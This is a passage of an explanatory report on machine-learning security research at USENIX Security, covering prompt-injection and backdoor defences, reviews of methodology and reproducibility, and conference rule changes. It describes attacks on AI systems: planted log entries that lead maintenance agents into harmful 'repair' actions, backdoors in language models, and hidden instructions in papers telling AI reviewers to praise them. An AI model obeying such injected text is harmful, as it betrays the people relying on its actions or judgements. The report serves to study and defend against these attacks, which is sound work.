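For StruQ, a defence from 2025, Sizhe Chen and three colleagues at Berkeley built a program that replaces the single stream of text with two marked sections, one for the developer's instructions and one for outside material. They then trained a model to ignore stray instructions in the material section, using examples that contained them. In their summary, published by USENIX, they report much better resistance to such instructions with little or no loss of quality. The defence requires retraining the model, so a developer who only rents access to one can't add it alone.

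In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), Jia, Shao and colleagues tested existing defences on more varied prompts and against attacks adapted to each defence. They also checked whether the protected models were still good at ordinary tasks. The defences did worse than their inventors had reported. Four of the team's six members had worked on the 2024 benchmark, so they were partly tightening their own standards.

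The applications have changed as well. *PIArena* (2026) separates benchmarks of general tasks, such as answering questions and summarising, from those that test agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. An injected instruction can do more damage when the model is an agent. In a 2026 paper on USENIX's list, Dario Pasquini and colleagues attacked agents that maintain computer systems. They sent requests that caused errors, and the system's logs recorded the errors along with a false explanation that the team had planted. Agents that read the logs then took harmful "repair" actions. The team's defence, which cleans the logs before the agent reads them, reliably blocked the attacks. It relies on logs having a fixed structure and little text from users, so it probably wouldn't work for emails or web pages.

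"Lethe", also from 2026, deals with backdoors that are already in a language model. Chen Chen and colleagues train a clean model on a small dataset and merge it with the suspect one, which weakens the planted behaviour. They also add relevant, harmless information to each prompt to draw the model away from the trigger. According to the abstract published by USENIX, the method outperformed 8 other defences in tests on 5 models against 8 attacks, and cut the success rate of advanced attacks by up to 98%. The team also reports that Lethe withstood attacks designed to get around it. Tests of this kind had exposed weaknesses in the prompt injection defences a year earlier.

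## What reviews of the literature found and how the organisers responded

Jia and colleagues retested prompt injection defences from one small group of papers. Four larger reviews looked for recurring weaknesses in research at the leading security conferences. All four include papers from USENIX Security, but only one gives separate figures for it.

### Errors in papers that use machine learning as a tool

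*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at the 2022 symposium, examined 30 papers from ten years of the four leading conferences. These papers use machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware, finding vulnerable code or inferring which website someone is visiting from encrypted traffic. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common errors, and a third helped settle disputes. When in doubt, they decided in the paper's favour.

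Every paper had at least three of the errors. In 90% of them, at least some of the data did not properly represent the real problem. In 73%, the researchers used information that would not be available in practice, such as malware samples newer than those in the test. Three more errors each affected over half the papers: testing only in the laboratory, choosing an unsuitable measure of performance, and overlooking attacks on the learning system itself. The papers discussed only 22% of these problems.

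In some of the errors, researchers misinterpret a correct number. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events can still raise more false alarms than correct ones if attacks are rare. If there are 100 harmless events for every attack, then 100 attacks come with 10,000 harmless events, and the detector raises 99 correct alarms and 100 false ones.

The team also reran published methods to see how much the errors changed the results. Researchers studying Android malware often get their harmless apps from Google's store and their malicious ones from Chinese stores. On data like this, a well-known detector called DREBIN found 96.4% of the malware. When both kinds of app came from Google's store, it found only 84.6%. Its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten out of eleven apps were harmless. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app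 was the web address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

In another test, a network intrusion detector built from 13 neural networks caught 88.2% of the attack traffic at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A simple rule that flagged unusual numbers of packets in a ten-second window caught 99.6%. The attack was so conspicuous that counting packets was enough to detect it, so the dataset was a poor test of a more complicated method.

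Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers as representative examples, not at random, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. They also don't give results by conference. The team contacted 135 of the researchers whose papers they had reviewed, and the 49 who replied largely accepted the criticism. All 49 agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the errors. On average they admitted to 2.8 errors, slightly fewer than the minimum the team had found in any paper.

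### Whether other researchers could reproduce the results

In a 2023 CCS paper, *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues tried to cover every paper with a machine learning component at the same four conferences from 2013 to 2022, and found 744. They searched for each paper's code, tried to run it and counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. They spent at most an hour setting up and fixing each program, and at most ten hours training a model.

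| Conference | Papers | With code | Code did not run | Results reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 232 | 92 | 53 | 21 |
| CCS | 236 | 96 | 53 | 19 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 124 | 61 | 30 | 11 |
| NDSS | 152 | 49 | 30 | 8 |

The team reproduced 23% of the USENIX Security papers that had code, compared with 18% at the other three conferences. Including papers without code, the figures are 9% and 7%. These differences are too small to conclude much from about the conferences. Most of the remaining programs ran but lacked parameters, files or usable output.

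The most common obstacle was software packages that had changed or disappeared since publication. Other problems were easier to avoid. One program printed only "DONE!", and one repository had more than 70 files and no instructions. By contrast, the team reproduced a paper on cookie consent in under ten minutes because it came with a trained model and thorough documentation.

The time limits probably make the results look somewhat worse than they are, since a model that needs weeks of training could easily miss its published score after ten hours. But a result can be reproducible and still wrong, as DREBIN's inflated score on the mixed app stores would be.

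### Language model papers

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is a similar review for large language models and shares three authors with the 2020 review. It covers 72 papers from 2023 and 2024, taken from the four security conferences and four software engineering conferences. About half study the security of language models, and the rest use them as a tool. At least 21 are from USENIX Security, more than any other conference, but the team published only combined results to avoid blaming individual authors.

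Every paper had at least one of nine problems, and the papers discussed fewer than 16% of the problems found. The most common problem, failing to identify the model precisely, affected 53 papers throughout and another 9 in part, and none of them mentioned it. A name such as "GPT-4" can refer to several versions, which may behave very differently, so a paper that gives only the name can't be checked properly, even if its authors share all their code. When the team repeated an experiment on detecting hate speech, one version found 82% of the hateful posts and another found 41%. In another test, attack prompts extracted a secret from one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo 4.6% of the time and from a later version 16.1% of the time.

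The review also found that 47 papers (65%) had a definite or likely leak of test data into training. When the team deliberately added a fifth of the test data to a model's training data, the model's F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.1. But 27 of the 47 cases were only "likely", a label that covers test data that was online before the model's training ended. The team tried to get seven models to complete 100 messages from one widely used dataset of vulnerable code, and none completed any. This doesn't rule out a leak, but some of the suspected cases may well be harmless.

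Another problem was text too long for the model. Of the 15 papers on detecting vulnerabilities, 8 used at least one model limited to 512 tokens at a time. About half the vulnerable functions in three standard datasets are longer than that, so the model's input may leave out the faulty line. Newer models accept much longer inputs, which should make this less common.

The reviewers' judgements were less consistent than in the 2020 study. Before they discussed their differences, their average agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figures for model names are probably more reliable than those for leaks, because a reviewer can check whether a paper gives the version.

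### Are the attacks realistic?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that much research on the security of machine learning concerns attacks that nobody would carry out, even if the results are sound and reproducible. Four of the six authors worked at companies, including Meta and Norton. They reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four security conferences from 2019 to 2021, again without separate results for USENIX Security.

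Of these papers, 89% covered only deep learning and 63% reported tests on images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 20% included experiments on a real machine learning system. Researchers also still used labels such as "black-box" inconsistently, a problem Suciu and colleagues had pointed out in 2018.

The title refers to how researchers usually make adversarial examples. They compute a gradient, which shows how to change each part of an input to push the model towards a wrong answer. To see whether criminals do this, the team looked at a security company's phishing detector, which analysed hundreds of thousands of web pages in July 2022 and could not confidently classify 9,174 of them. The team went through about half of those and picked out 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to fool the detector. These pages used simple tricks that don't require a gradient,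 such as blurring or cropping a logo, changing how the company's name was written, or leaving the name out.

This evidence is incomplete because the sample contains only pages the detector classified with low confidence, which excludes any page it confidently misclassified. The team also acknowledged that they couldn't be certain how a given page was made.

Their account of Facebook's defences against spam gives another reason for doubt. A spammer has to get past checks for automated activity, fake accounts and unusual behaviour before the system classifies the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check stopped them. Many published attacks assume that the attacker can send a model thousands of inputs and see every answer, but Facebook's first layer of checks is designed to prevent that.

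Counting queries can also be a poor measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to disguise phishing pages, the winning entry needed 320 queries and the third-placed entry needed 608. But the winning entry took two people 42 days, while the third-placed entry took one person 12 days, so a criminal would probably prefer the third-placed method.

The main reply is that researchers should study an attack before criminals start using it. Apruzzese and colleagues partly agree: they consider it appropriate for researchers to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, and mainly object to treating such attacks as urgent for companies without considering their cost. Arp and colleagues go further and recommend testing against attackers who know the system and adapt to it. This follows the long-standing principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

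*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey presented at the 2024 symposium, compared the six most studied attacks with the way 271 practitioners used AI. All six were relevant in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than they would in reality.

Prompt injection is a useful test because people outside research now use it. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 papers posted online, from 14 institutions in eight countries, contained instructions, hidden in white text or tiny type, for AI tools to review them favourably. Nikkei did not establish whether the instructions changed any reviews.

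The authors needed no gradients or access to the model, only a guess that some reviewers would paste papers into a chatbot, which supports the critics' argument about method. But Liu and colleagues had defined and tested this kind of attack in 2023, which supports the researchers on timing. Studying the attack early was useful here because it helped researchers understand a weakness that any attacker could easily exploit. The case gives much weaker support to research on attacks that require detailed knowledge of a model.

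### Scope and threat models

The organisers now have rules on several of these points. They haven't linked the rules to particular reviews, so whether the reviews influenced them is a guess based on timing and content.

USENIX first included guidance on machine learning submissions in its call for the 2026 symposium, having set no special conditions for them in the 2025 call. By late July 2025, it warned authors in the 2026 call to read a separate section "to prevent desk rejection". The first version of the guidance referred to "AI-focused contributions", but by January 2026 USENIX had changed this to "ML-focused contributions". The guidance for 2027 is almost identical.

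In its guidance on machine learning papers, USENIX says the symposium "remains a systems security venue" and requires these papers to be relevant to systems security researchers in general. The chairs will desk-reject papers they consider out of scope. They could already desk-reject any paper without a clear application to security or privacy, so the guidance mainly makes an existing power more explicit for machine learning.

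Each paper needs a threat model that covers four things:

- who the attackers are
- which parts of the system they can attack, including parts other than the learning algorithm
- how general the attack is
- how practical it is

The second and fourth points closely match what Apruzzese and colleagues had asked for, which was that threat models cover every component of a system and include cost estimates for both attacker and defender. The organisers' version is milder, since authors have to discuss practicality but don't have to show that anyone has used the attack or calculate what it would cost.

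Papers on robustness, meaning how well a model copes with altered inputs, must include an adversary who deliberately tries to affect the system. A defence against someone who puts stickers on road signs to mislead a car's camera could be in scope, but a method that helps the camera recognise signs in fog would not be, even if the two methods were technically similar. Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and attacks on training data remain on the list of suitable topics, so the rule excludes only general work on reliability.

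### Artifacts, ethics and replication

USENIX Security has had a committee to evaluate artifacts since 2020. According to Olszewski and colleagues, authors submitted 40 artifacts across all topics that year, 37 in 2021 (about 15% of papers) and 114 in 2022 (about 45%). Of the 114, the committee confirmed that 107 were available, 98 worked and 65 reproduced their papers' results.

The same study found no statistically significant change in how often machine learning papers came with code after 2020 (p = 0.068). This is only weak evidence that the committee made no difference, because the test covered all four conferences and only USENIX Security had such a committee during the period. Among USENIX Security papers, evaluated code worked more often than unevaluated code, but this may be because authors with working code were more willing to submit it.

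The organisers have since moved from voluntary evaluation to a general requirement, while their rules on ethics and replication have gone in the other direction:

| Subject | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | Available before the final paper is due, or a justification | Available at submission, or an explanation | Same as 2026, with three extra days to upload |
| Discussion of ethics | Required | Required, in a separate appendix | Encouraged |
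| Replication papers | Invited | Invited | Not accepted |

Under the 2025 policy, USENIX could reject a paper that didn't comply, and could bar authors from future submission cycles if they promised to share artifacts and didn't. The 2026 rules moved the deadline for sharing artifacts earlier so that reviewers could use them when judging a paper. USENIX also made acceptance conditional on keeping the artifacts public. Authors can still withhold material for reasons such as licensing or the risk of misuse.

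These rules address the most basic problem the reproducibility study found, that 60% of papers had no code. They do less about the fact that over half the available code didn't run. The committee checks that every accepted paper's artifacts are available, but checking that they work is still optional. Researchers who study commercial language models also don't control part of their experiment. They can record the exact model version, as Evertz and colleagues recommend, but the company may later withdraw it.

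In the 2026 ethics rules, the organisers asked authors to identify everyone their research might affect, describe the possible harms and explain why they went ahead. Researchers who test live services, including those that provide access to AI models, had to consider the costs to the provider and the effects on other users. The chairs could reject a paper without review if its ethics statement was inadequate.

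For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. The organisers expect most papers that use established methods to need little ethical analysis, and they want to concentrate on new or serious risks. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper and can ask authors for more information. The change should save a good deal of routine writing, but authors who don't recognise a risk are the least likely to write about it voluntarily.

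The decision to stop accepting replication papers is harder to reconcile with the open science policy. In 2025, the organisers invited studies that "verify, refute, or refine" earlier results, and they did so again for 2026. The 2027 call lists "No Replication submissions" among its main changes, without giving a reason. Authors must still make their work easier to check, but other researchers who check it no longer have a dedicated way to publish their results. They may be able to include some of that work in a review of a whole research area, which the symposium still accepts.

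### The case for a separate conference

Some researchers preferred to create a conference specifically for this work, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which first met in 2023. Its organisers wanted to form a single community of trustworthy machine learning researchers, who had been publishing at separate security and machine learning conferences.

A separate conference can accept work that the USENIX Security rules exclude. The research on road signs in fog and the defence against stickers could appear in the same session, which makes sense if both depend on understanding why a model fails. The conference can also recruit more reviewers with a machine learning background, who may be better at noticing errors such as a leak of test data. Arp and colleagues found this error in many papers that had passed review at security conferences.

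The argument for keeping the work at USENIX Security is that attackers face whole systems. The Facebook example shows that testing one model may reveal little about the defences around it. Several of the symposium's papers, such as the "BarraCUDA" attack on chips and the study of unsafe model files, also depend on knowledge of other parts of computing. Specialists in hardware and software are more likely to review such papers well and to learn from them.

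However, publishing at a systems conference has not been enough to make the research realistic. All 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed came from the leading security conferences, and only a fifth tested a real system. They published this criticism at the first SaTML. A similar review of SaTML's papers would help show whether a specialist conference publishes more realistic research.
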